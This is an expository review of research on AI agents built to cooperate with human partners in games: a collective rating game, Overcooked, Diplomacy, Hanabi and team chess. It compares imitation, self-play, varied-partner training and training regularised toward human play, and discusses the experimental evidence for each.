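The advantage for imitation in the first two rows comes from groups in which all four bots copied collaborators, although only 13% of players rated like collaborators under payment by rank. A faithful imitation of the whole population would reproduce its mix of types, and the all-human group, at 0.40, is the closest to that in the table. People grouped with bots that imitated defectors, who are just as human, scored only 0.31. Copying collaborators instead of defectors therefore raised the participant's score by 0.25, about three times the gap between collaborator and optimised bots. A designer who chooses to copy collaborators because they help the group is already designing for the group's result, not only imitating people.

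How well copying people works also depends on the situation in which they were recorded. Takko, Monsivais and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Agent Coordination in a Group Formation Game*, had 30 players in three colours swap places on a network so that each colour would form a connected cluster. They fitted their agents to people from an earlier game that rewarded only the progress of all three colours together. They then put 15 of these agents among 15 people who could earn 12 of their 20 points from their own colour. All-human groups reached the maximum in every game, and the mixed groups did worse. The agents kept swapping to form complete clusters and broke up smaller ones that were already earning points. The mixed games came last, so lack of practice does not explain the drop. Copying cooperative people improved results in the rating game but worsened them here, where the copied behaviour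 did not suit the new rewards.

The optimised bots had a similar problem with their partners. In simulation, a fifth bot in the person's place scored 0.67 on average, while the person scored 0.48. People finished first of the five in 66% of cases and last in 19%, and the team suspects that those who finished last had not worked out what the bots were doing. The bots' behaviour may have been hard to work out because they leave very few marks. Only 13 cells are worth more than 50, so four bots that each open three cells at random will leave no stars in the first round about half the time. The bots are probably also easy to mislead because they rely on colour. A person who puts five stars on a worthless cell can draw all four bots towards it.

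A fairer test of optimisation would use an agent tuned to maximise the group's total score when playing alongside human-like partners. The team's model could produce such an agent, but none of the ten conditions included one. The cooking-game experiments in the next section do compare agents trained with copies of themselves to agents trained with a human model.

### Helpful bots and deceptive people

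People scored higher and became more deceptive when more of the bots were collaborators. Someone with four honest partners gets reliable marks whatever they do, so they can use these marks while hiding their own finds. In the rank-paid human groups of the team's earlier study, defectors came first more often than their numbers would predict, and collaborators less often. When most of their partners were defectors, people became more neutral or more honest. The team suggests that these people wanted to leave at least some good marks for themselves, which fits how they rated when they played alone.

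The deception earned people less than they may have thought. The researchers paid them by their rank among the five people in the room, but each person played in a separate game, so misleading the bots could not lower a human rival's score. It may even have hurt the deceiver, because misled bots leave worse marks. The results therefore show how people treat partners they take for human competitors.

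Deception also did not cancel the benefit of honest bots, but this result was easy to get because one person supplied only a fifth of the ratings and bots supplied the rest. If a single honest bot joined four people and made each of them a little more deceptive, the group could lose more information than the bot added. The experiment did not test groups that combined several people with bots.

### A model of the response

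To describe how people change type, the team used two features of the finished grid. One is P, the average value of the rated cells, weighted by their stars and divided by 99. If half of the stars lie on a cell worth 80 and half on a cell worth 20, P is 50/99, or about 0.51. The other is the effective number of rated cells:

I = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of stars)

Ten cells with equal shares give I = 10. If one cell has half of the stars and ten others divide the rest equally, I is only 3.6. The model then predicts

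share of collaborators = 0.25 + c₁P̂ + c₂Î

share of defectors = 0.30 − d₁P̂ − d₂Î

and the remaining players are neutral. The hats mean that each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average, 0.25 and 0.30 are the average shares over the ten conditions, and all four coefficients are positive.

When collaborator bots replace defectors, stars lie on better cells, which predicts more honesty, but also on fewer cells, which predicts more deception. Deception rose, so the second effect must outweigh the first.

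In the adaptive version, a simulated player calculates P and I after each game and draws its type for the next game from the predicted shares. The mix of types settles at the same values whatever the starting mix, and the simulated scores follow the same trends as the human scores.

The formula fits loosely, with its two features explaining 45% of the variation in the shares of each type. Adding the player's rank raises this to 76%, but the larger model fits six coefficients to 20 numbers. The paper also contradicts itself on the effect of rank, describing better-placed players as more honest in one passage and less honest in another.

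Still, this human model reacts to the agent, which a fixed record of human behaviour cannot do. Its predictions are weakest for people who played with the optimised bots. These people were the most honest of all, although the optimised bots were strong collaborators, as the collaborator bots were. The team explains this honesty as people following a norm that the bots set. But the collaborator bots set an equally steady example, and people deceived more when playing with them. Perhaps the optimised bots left the grid so empty that people needed their own stars as notes. A designer who tuned bots against this model would be relying on it to predict how people respond to unfamiliar bots, where its predictions are weakest.

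### Exploitation in other games

People also take advantage of helpful agents by doing less themselves. In *The art of compensation* (2024), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues simulated a game in which each member of a group either pays into a common fund or keeps everything. If too few pay, all members risk losing what they have left. Suppose everyone starts with 10, a contribution costs 1 and the risk of loss is 90%. A player whose contribution decides the outcome keeps 9 by paying and an average of 1 by refusing. If the artificial members have already paid enough to remove that risk, the player keeps 9 by paying and 10 by refusing.

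The simulated players imitated whoever was doing better. When the risk was high and the artificial agents were generous, the other players contributed much less. When the agents contributed too little, the others made up the difference. At low risk, helpful agents made groups succeed more often, and the others contributed as much as before. Terrucha and colleagues also describe an experiment with real people in which three of the six group members were artificial agents that had succeeded in earlier rounds of the research. The mixed groups avoided disaster no more often than all-human ones, but their human members kept more money. Contributing less in this way is milder than false rating, since it leaves the agents' contribution intact.

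People in the rating game did not know about the bots, and knowing could change their behaviour in either direction. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a few hidden bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation, while groups with identifiable bots did no better than people alone. Terrucha and colleagues cite evidence that people cheat machines more readily than other people, so disclosure might bring more deceptive ratings. Yet in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis found that bots that changed who dealt with whom increased cooperation even when people knew they were bots. Those bots did not depend on anyone returning a favour.

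A designer can also change what people compete for instead of changing the bots. A summary of a doctoral thesis on the same game, from the Toulouse research centre CRCA-CBI, covers 16 series of experiments under different rules. Competition within a group led to deceptive ratings, whereas competition between two groups made members cooperate with their own side. The first row of the simulations is consistent with this, since agents that shared a single objective had no reason to mislead one another.

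## A cooking game: copying people, ignoring them or training with a model of them

The optimised bots in the rating game suited groups of their own copies, and no condition included bots tuned to play with people. Carroll and colleagues had compared these two kinds of bot in 2019, in a cooking game where two players share one score. The agent trained with a model of people did best. Later researchers improved on it without training on human recordings, by varying the agent's partners, its kitchens or both.

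### Why a partner's mistake can cost so much

Carroll and colleagues begin with two small games in which the agent chooses left or right and a person then makes the final choice.

In the competitive game, the person tries to keep the agent's score low. The agent goes right because that branch gives it 3 even against the person's best reply. If the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. Planning for a perfect opponent therefore guarantees the agent a minimum score, and the opponent's mistakes can only raise the score above that minimum.

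In the shared-reward game, the agent goes left because both players could earn 8, but if the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game. An agent that plans for a perfect partner can score no higher than it planned, and the partner's mistakes can only lower the score.

With a human model, the agent could weigh this risk. If the person errs with probability q, the left branch is worth 8 − 7q on average. If the right branch always gave 5, the agent should go right whenever q is above 3/7, or about 43%. An agent fully trained in self-play has a partner that rarely makes such errors, so it goes left. Self-play's success in Go and chess is therefore poor evidence that it produces good partners.

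### The kitchens, the recordings and the agents

The cooking game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, collect the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of them.

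The team built five kitchens and recorded pairs of people playing in each:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Recorded games |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other unless they circulate the same way | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve soup alone | 12 |
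| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them round it | 15 |

These figures leave out games that were too short or that scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone, so the remaining recordings come from fairly competent pairs.

For each kitchen, the team split the games into two halves and trained a behaviour clone on each. One clone served as the human model during training. The other, the human proxy, stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests, so an agent could not do well just by learning the quirks of its training partner. But both clones were trained with the same method on games from the same pool of players, and Carroll and colleagues think they resembled each other more than either resembled a real person.

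The clones were crude models whose input was 64 hand-picked numbers describing the kitchen, such as the distance to the nearest onion. They sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the team made them move at random whenever they stayed in one place for three steps. When paired with copies of themselves, most scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens but much worse in the last two.

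Four kinds of agent then played with the proxy. The imitation agent was the training clone. The self-play agent had trained with copies of itself. The population-trained agent came from a group of three that played in every pairing, with the worst regularly replaced by an altered copy of the best. The fourth agent had learned a best response to the training clone by reinforcement learning. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start let it do the cooking, so the researchers started the fourth agent with self-play and gradually brought in the clone.

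### The ranking, with the proxy and with people

When paired with the proxy, the best response generally scored higher than the imitation agent, which in turn outscored the self-play and population-trained agents, although those had scored very well with agents like themselves. An agent trained with the proxy scored higher than the best response, and the gap between them shows how much the inaccurate human model lowered the best response's score.

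The team then tested three of the agents with 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best response did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the other two. Over all kitchens, it beat both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games, many of them removed because the person obstructed the agent instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

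The imitation agent did not play with real people. Carroll and colleagues infer that it would have scored lower with them than the best response did. Their reasons are that in some kitchens a person paired with the best response outscored two people playing together, and that an imitation agent rarely outperforms the people it copies. The inference is weaker for kitchens where the pair with the best response did not outscore two people.

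The differences may be smaller with real people because people can adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone stood in the way. People learned to keep clear, which the proxy could not do. Tests with a proxy can therefore exaggerate how badly a rigid agent will do with people. An agent trained with an unchanging clone also cannot learn to take advantage of how people adapt, though other researchers have trained agents in this game to influence their partners.

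### Why the copy came second

The self-play agents had become too specialised. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring they usually moved in only one direction for each job and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

The imitation agent had learned from people who used both pots and walked both ways round, so its training data covered these situations. But it also reproduced human slowness and error, because it was trained to match people's moves rather than to serve soup.

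The best response learned to use either pot. In the ring, it took the shorter route when fetching a finished soup, even if the person was in the way, but usually followed the person's direction when carrying onions. It learned when to hold its course and when to give way by finding which earned more points with a human-like partner. Carroll and colleagues base this account on watching games and present it as speculation.

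### How a wrong model defeated the planners

The team also tried agents that search for a good plan instead of learning a policy, though only in two kitchens. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It outscored self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but did far worse with the proxy, largely because its plans relied on the partner moving at the ideal speed.

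Another planner searched for the best plan given the moves a human model predicted. It did well when that model was the proxy itself. When it used the training clone to predict the proxy, the planner and the proxy often got stuck for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

The team had made every player take its single most likely action to keep the search manageable. As a result, two players that return to an earlier situation will repeat the same moves indefinitely. For example, the planner may wait because it predicts that its partner will step aside, while the partner waits too. Nothing in the kitchen changes, so the planner makes the same wrong prediction at the next step.

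The reinforcement-learning agent used the same imperfect clone but had trained with a version that chose its actions partly at random. It had therefore practised in many situations that the most likely actions would never have produced. The clone may have helped because it was unpredictable, not because it resembled a human. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since population training was also supposed to provide variety and had not helped. But they suggested testing it by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force self-play to find more general ways of coordinating.

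### Varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, looked for variety in the partners instead. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting values, and save each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Train a new agent to play well with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learn.

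The 32 agents settle on different conventions, and their saved versions differ in skill. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The table shows how many soups each pair delivered per game, averaged over the five kitchens, when the agent trained with all the saved versions or only with the fully trained ones.

| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with experts only |
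|---|---|---|
| Clone of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with unskilled partners helped more than training with partners that followed many different conventions. When the agent played with the human clone, expanding its training pool from 4 self-play agents to 128 raised deliveries only from 8.4 to 10.8.

The team then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with different agents. Pairs that included the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than pairs that included a best response to a clone (p < 0.001). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.047). Although the fictitious co-play agent had not learned by copying people, it used the two pots almost equally, as they did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

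The experiment compared 96 varied partners with a single human clone, which had learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, so it does not show that human data is useless. A pool of varied human clones would have been a fairer comparison, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. People preferred the best response to a clone over a population-trained agent (p = 0.003), although the two did not differ significantly in soups delivered. Training with a human model may therefore have improved the experience in a way the score did not measure.

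The team still used human recordings to build a proxy for human players. They chose which agents to try with people based on tests with artificial partners, including this proxy.

### Varied kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Their agent trained only with itself, but in kitchens that a program generated at random from up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possible arrangements. The training kitchens did not include the five standard ones.

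A simpler game suggests why new surroundings might prepare an agent for new partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, agents trained by self-play can learn a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the reverse. When the squares and starting points change every time, a fixed rule stops working, and the agent has to respond to where its partner is. Agents trained this way had not seen the original arrangement in training, but they scored 0.931 in it with unfamiliar partners, close to the 0.955 of a player that always responds perfectly.

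In the cooking game, Jha and colleagues tested several agents with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two hardest kitchens. The agent trained across kitchens outscored fictitious co-play, even though the fictitious co-play agent had trained in the test kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. But people rated the cross-kitchen agent above E3T, and it collided with them least often. The researchers suggest that it gave way too readily when people followed a poor strategy, which would lower the score but make the agent more pleasant to work with.

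### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues also tried to combine the two kinds of variety by using E3T's partly random partners in changing kitchens. The average score with unfamiliar artificial partners in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They attribute the drop to the extra noise, which would probably have required larger networks and longer training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work. They first trained self-play partners across random kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trained with versions of six of these partners, again across random kitchens. Its objective was

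average of J_m(π, p) − λL

Here J_m(π, p) is the return when policy π plays with partner p in kitchen m, and the average is over all training kitchens and partners. L is the agent's error in predicting what the kitchen will look like after the next step, and λ sets how much that error counts. For each prediction, the error is −log of the probability the agent gave to what happened. The error is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for 0.5.

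The agent knows its own next action but not its partner's, so it must anticipate the partner to predict the next state well. Its training therefore encourages it to build something like a human model, without any human examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 73 people, each assigned to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one 200-step game with the new agent and one with each of five others, in random order. The others were fictitious co-play, the cross-kitchen agent, two methods that deliberately make the partner pool more varied (MEP and CoMeDi), and one that rewards the agent for identifying its partner (PACE). The new agent scored significantly higher on average than all five. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The paper plots the scores and ratings but doesn't give their values.

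This is strong evidence for combining the two kinds of variety, because all the rivals except the cross-kitchen agent had trained in the kitchens used for the test. It is less informative about human data, because none of the six agents had trained with a human clone. The comparison also left out E3T, which had outscored the cross-kitchen agent in Jha and colleagues' experiment.

Prediction seems to have helped the agent judge its partner's skill. Removing it clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar artificial partners, though the team did not test that version with people. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, the same classifier's output loosely tracked how much experience they said they had.

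The agent also acted on the difference. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot held two onions and the nearer pot held one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot and left the partner to bring the last one. With a beginner, it tended to use the upper pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. This makes up for a partner's weakness without needing recordings of people who have it. But Zhang and colleagues caution that the agent's internal state captures general skill more than a particular partner's intentions.

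### What human data can still add

Training an agent with a poor human model can be worse than training it without one. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained clones on 20 games from different kitchens, using a simulated person fitted partly to real data. An ordinary clone never completed a delivery when paired with itself in new kitchens, and an agent trained with it did worse than one trained by self-play. Yet this clone predicted moves about as accurately as much better human models. People wait in about 55% of time steps, so the clone could get a low error by overestimating how often they wait.

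The remedy was to start the clone from the network of a skilled self-play agent and then adjust it to the human data, so that it had to learn only how people differ from good play from the scarce recordings. An agent trained as the best response to this improved model scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by a small margin. These tests used simulated partners, so the result still needs confirmation with real people.

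Yang and colleagues argue that human data remains necessary where the details of human error matter. They also observe that people in this game differ from self-play agents mainly in speed, not strategy, which favours methods that train without human data. A half-trained agent can stand in for a slow or clumsy cook. But self-play would not lead artificial partners to underestimate large numbers as people do, and *Crowd control* needed human answers to find its correction of 0.9. The case for recording people is therefore stronger when their biases are less like ordinary lack of skill.

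Varied training also does not reveal what people want. Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if that reward does not match how people approach the task. Recordings of human play can help, for instance when training penalises an agent for playing differently from people.

Human data is also needed for testing, but even with good data, an average score is a limited test. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote specific checks for the cooking game. In one, a partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, and the agent has to move aside. In another, the partner stops playing and the agent has to take over its work. None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the full set, while a hand-designed planner scored at least 75% in every category. Training from more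 varied starting situations improved results on these checks but lowered average reward, so choosing agents by average reward could favour less reliable ones. These checks predate fictitious co-play and the methods that followed it.

### From two players to larger groups

Larger groups have many more conventions to learn. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested this with four artificial agents that start at the centre of a grid and must each reach a different one of four destinations. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the destinations, and agents trained separately may have learned different ones.

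| Training method | Score with own copies | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990 | 77 |
| E3T | 990 | 131 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 |

State blocking penalises training partners for coming close to selected situations, so they have to find other ways to complete the task. The main agent then learns to work with these partners and with copies of itself. In tests with 40 people, this method also outscored self-play, fictitious co-play, E3T and the cross-kitchen agent in all five kitchens of the two-player cooking game. Zhang and colleagues did not include state blocking in their comparison.

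Fictitious co-play worked well with one partner in the kitchen but poorly with three on the grid. Strouse and colleagues had warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large pool of partners. With 96 saved versions, an agent has 96 possible partners in a two-player game. In a group of four, it has 152,096 possible sets of three partners, even if their positions do not matter. Ten players could divide ten destinations, one each, in more than 3.6 million ways.

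State blocking can train agents for groups of four without covering every combination by brute force, but no people took part in the four-agent task. A person in such a group would adapt to three agents at once, and the agents would have to work out which changes in the group's behaviour came from that person.

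## Diplomacy and chess: giving up some strength to suit human partners

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Taking a defended province usually requires support from a second unit, which may belong to a rival, so players need temporary allies even though only one player can win. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

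Many games end in a draw. Each player's score is then the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of those squares for all players. If five survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the leader scores 100/250, or 40%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

### Why self-play worked for two players and failed for seven

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side to play.

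In the seven-player game, the team compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that plans ahead using what it has learned from human games. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11%, less than an equal share of about 14%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA was therefore very strong among its own copies but mediocre among players with more human habits.

Self-play can protect an agent against any opponent in a two-player contest, but not in a seven-player game where players need allies. Two neighbours attacking a third have to agree on who attacks, who supports and where, and a support order has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly. These arrangements are conventions, like driving on the left or the right, and self-play may settle on ones that people never use, or on different ones in different training runs. When the team put one DORA agent among six from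 a separate training run, it scored 7.5%. When the two runs swapped roles, the lone agent scored 3.2%.

Starting self-play from a policy learned from human games helped a great deal. The resulting agent scored 36% against six SearchBots, but it still drifted away from human play as it trained.

### A penalty for leaving human habits

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a way to limit this drift. Their method, piKL, gives the agent a reward for its result and a penalty for departing from an imitation policy τ, which they had trained to predict human moves. The agent maximises

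u(π) − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the agent's actions of ln(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the agent acts exactly as the imitation policy does, and it grows when the agent often takes actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets the price of being unusual. The policy that maximises the whole expression chooses each action with a probability proportional to

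τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in a certain position attack east 90% of the time and west 10% of the time, and that attacking east scores 0.2 for the agent while attacking west scores 0.3. An agent that copies people exactly scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average and incurs no penalty. An agent that always attacks west scores 0.3 but incurs a penalty of λ × ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3λ.

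| λ | Value of copying people | Value of always going west | How often the best policy goes west |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (high) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 23% |
| 0.01 (low) | 0.21 | 0.277 | 99.96% |

At the high λ, the agent mostly keeps the human habit but shifts slightly towards the better move, while at the low λ it almost always takes the better move. Even at a low λ, though, the agent stays close to human habits when the moves are almost equally good. If west were better by only 0.001, the agent with λ = 0.01 would go west 11% of the time, nearly the human rate.

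In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that an agent with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With a much smaller penalty (λ = 0.001), the agent scored about 5% higher than the same search with no penalty and also predicted human orders better.

### One λ for the agent, another for everybody else

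The example assumed that the value of each attack was fixed. Suppose instead that an attack fails unless a neighbour supports it, and that both write their orders at the same time. If the neighbour follows the human habit, attacking east is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and attacking west is worth 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. An agent that expects this will attack east even if its own λ is zero. An agent that expects the neighbour to optimise as freely as it does may attack west and count on support, but a human neighbour would not give that support nine times in ten.

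What the agent assumes about others can therefore matter more than how closely it copies people itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built an agent, Diplodocus, that uses separate values of λ for the two purposes:

| λ assumed for the others | λ the agent plays | Resulting agent |
|---|---|---|
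| Very high | Very high | Imitation agent |
| Very high | Zero | Best response to a clone |
| Zero | Zero | Self-play equilibrium |
| Drawn from 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.0001 | Diplodocus |

On each turn, Diplodocus computes an equilibrium among players whose λ it draws at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It then plays using the lowest value. In this calculation, the other players do not know the agent's λ, as real opponents would not. All the values are higher on the opening turn so that the agent varies its openings much as people do.

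The range of values represents players who differ in how carefully they plan. Training with a cloned human partner is like assuming a very high λ for everyone. This would make the other players too careless, because clones blunder more often than the people they copy, and the agent would learn to rely on mistakes that real opponents seldom make.

### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus trained with different ranges of λ. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid the participants by the hour to discourage cheating.

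| Agent (50 games each) | Average score | Place by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than any other participant who played more than two games. The Elo rating, which also accounts for opponents' strength, covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

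The standard error of the first three scores is 4 points, so the tournament does not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than the best response to a clone. The gap was clearer in a separate test in a mixed population of programs, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and the best response scored 18%.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak while the other two admired it. Their comments were more consistent about the best response to a clone, which issued many support orders, some of them nonsensical. One expert pointed out that offering an alliance to every neighbour at once gives none of them any information.

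The agents were rewarded in training for their own score, and the scores in a game always add up to 100%. When Diplodocus-High took 27%, the six people averaged about 12.2%, compared with 14.5% when the seventh player was DORA, so they did better with the less compatible agent. Diplodocus shows that an agent can fit in with human conventions and score well against people, but it did not benefit the group.

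### The same penalty when the score is shared

The cooperative card game Hanabi provides a test in which the agent's success is also the person's. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, adapted piKL to the game in three steps:

1. They trained a clone on about 235,000 human games, then used it with penalised search at several values of λ to produce human-like players of different strengths. A second network learned to imitate all of these players.
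2. They trained a best response to this improved human model, with a small penalty for departing from the original clone.
3. During play, the agent searched ahead before each move but stayed close to its trained policy unless the search revealed a serious mistake.

In the main experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played with three partners. They averaged 17.2 out of 25 with the new agent, 16.7 with an ordinary best response to a clone and 14.5 with a human expert they did not know. Beginners gained most from the agents, averaging more than 14 with either one and 9 with the human experts. Expert testers did far better with other experts (23.1) than with either agent, probably because experts share well-known conventions.

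The gap between the two agents was not statistically significant. When experts then played repeatedly with both, the new agent averaged 22.2 and the ordinary best response 21.2 (p = 0.097). The evidence for the penalty is therefore suggestive at best, and Hu and colleagues did not test the three steps separately. The ordinary best response had averaged 23.2 with the clone it trained on, but only 16.7 with the mixed group of testers. Part of that drop reflects differences in skill, but the team also suspects that the agent had learned to exploit the clone's peculiarities.

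### Two ways to share a chess game

People can play chess in teams, where each player's goal is the team's result. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used two such formats in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* to test whether a strong program can learn to play well with a weak partner.

In the tag-team format, a fair coin flip before every move determines whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and the partners may not consult each other. In hand and brain, a format popular with grandmasters and amateurs, the "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. The strong partner was always the brain.

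The weak partner was Maia, a family of engines that four members of the team had earlier trained to predict human moves. Each Maia learned from millions of online games between players of similar strength. Maia 1100, the weakest, imitates players at about the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess and predicts their moves correctly about half the time. The standard strong engine was Leela, which learns by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

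The team built three alternatives to Leela:

- Tree looks ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it plans as if Maia would make all the later moves.
- Expector knows who the other players are. In the tag-team format, it averages over the four possible results of the next two coin flips and picks the move with the best chance of winning. As the brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
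- Attuned is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each played with Maia 1100 as its partner, against a team of Leela and another Maia 1100. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2, so equal teams would each have a win share of 50%. Where the paper gives two slightly different figures, the table shows both.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
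|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 4.5–12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Tree scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but a team with Tree as the brain beat a team with Leela as the brain. Tree is much stronger than Maia and still plans around the moves Maia would make. Weakness by itself does not explain the result, because a second Maia did badly in the same role.

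### Helping a partner and trapping an opponent

To see where Expector's advantage came from, Hamade and colleagues used Leela to estimate how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, Expector lost 1.37 percentage points per move and the opposing Leela lost 1.16. Expector's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's. Expector's own moves were therefore about 0.2 points worse than Leela's, but its weak partner's moves were about 0.8 points better than those of Leela's partner.

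Two effects contributed, helping and tricking. An agent helps when it leaves its partner a position in which the partner makes smaller mistakes on its next turn, and it tricks when it leaves the opposing Maia a position in which that player makes a larger mistake. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more after a move by Expector than after a move by Expector's partner. Leela's moves had no such effect.

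The researchers then built versions of Expector that each pursued only one effect. The version that only set traps won 62.5%, the version that only helped its partner won 57%, and the full version won 66.5%. More of the advantage came from exploiting the other team's weak player than from supporting its own. The overall result is therefore less informative about purely cooperative work, where there is nobody to trap. The 57% is more relevant there, and the version that achieved it still beat Leela.

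Attuned had no measurable helping effect. It set some traps, and it also steered games towards positions that suited its team many moves later.

Hand and brain shows how often the brain and the hand want the same move. Tree and its Maia agreed 60% of the time, while Leela and its Maia agreed 44%. Disagreement hurts the team when the brain names a piece with one move in mind and the hand, who wanted to move something else, plays a worse move with that piece. This happened in 14% of Tree's turns and 21% of Leela's. But when Maia played every move by itself, which removes all disagreement, it won only 40% against the team of Leela and Maia. So a useful brain has to overrule its partner on some moves, but only where the partner is likely to find the intended alternative.

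### Engines in place of people

All the weak partners in these experiments were engines that imitate people. Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work, but they checked what happens when an agent's model of its partner is wrong.

The researchers replaced both teams' weak players with Maia 1900, which imitates much better players. Agents designed for Maia 1100 now won between 37.5% and 53%, depending on the agent and the format, and half of them lost to Leela's team. In the opposite case, agents designed for Maia 1900 but paired with Maia 1100 always beat Leela's team, by up to 57% to 43%. The researchers suggest that agents designed for the weaker player take more risks to set traps, which a better player does not fall for.

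They then tested Expector with engines that imitate 23 individual Lichess players, while Expector used only the generic Maia with the nearest rating. Its median win share fell to 53%, though it was significantly ahead with 18 of the 23. Expector won only 44% with a deliberately weakened conventional engine that matched Maia 1100 in strength but not in style. Knowing how good a partner is is therefore not enough if the partner makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

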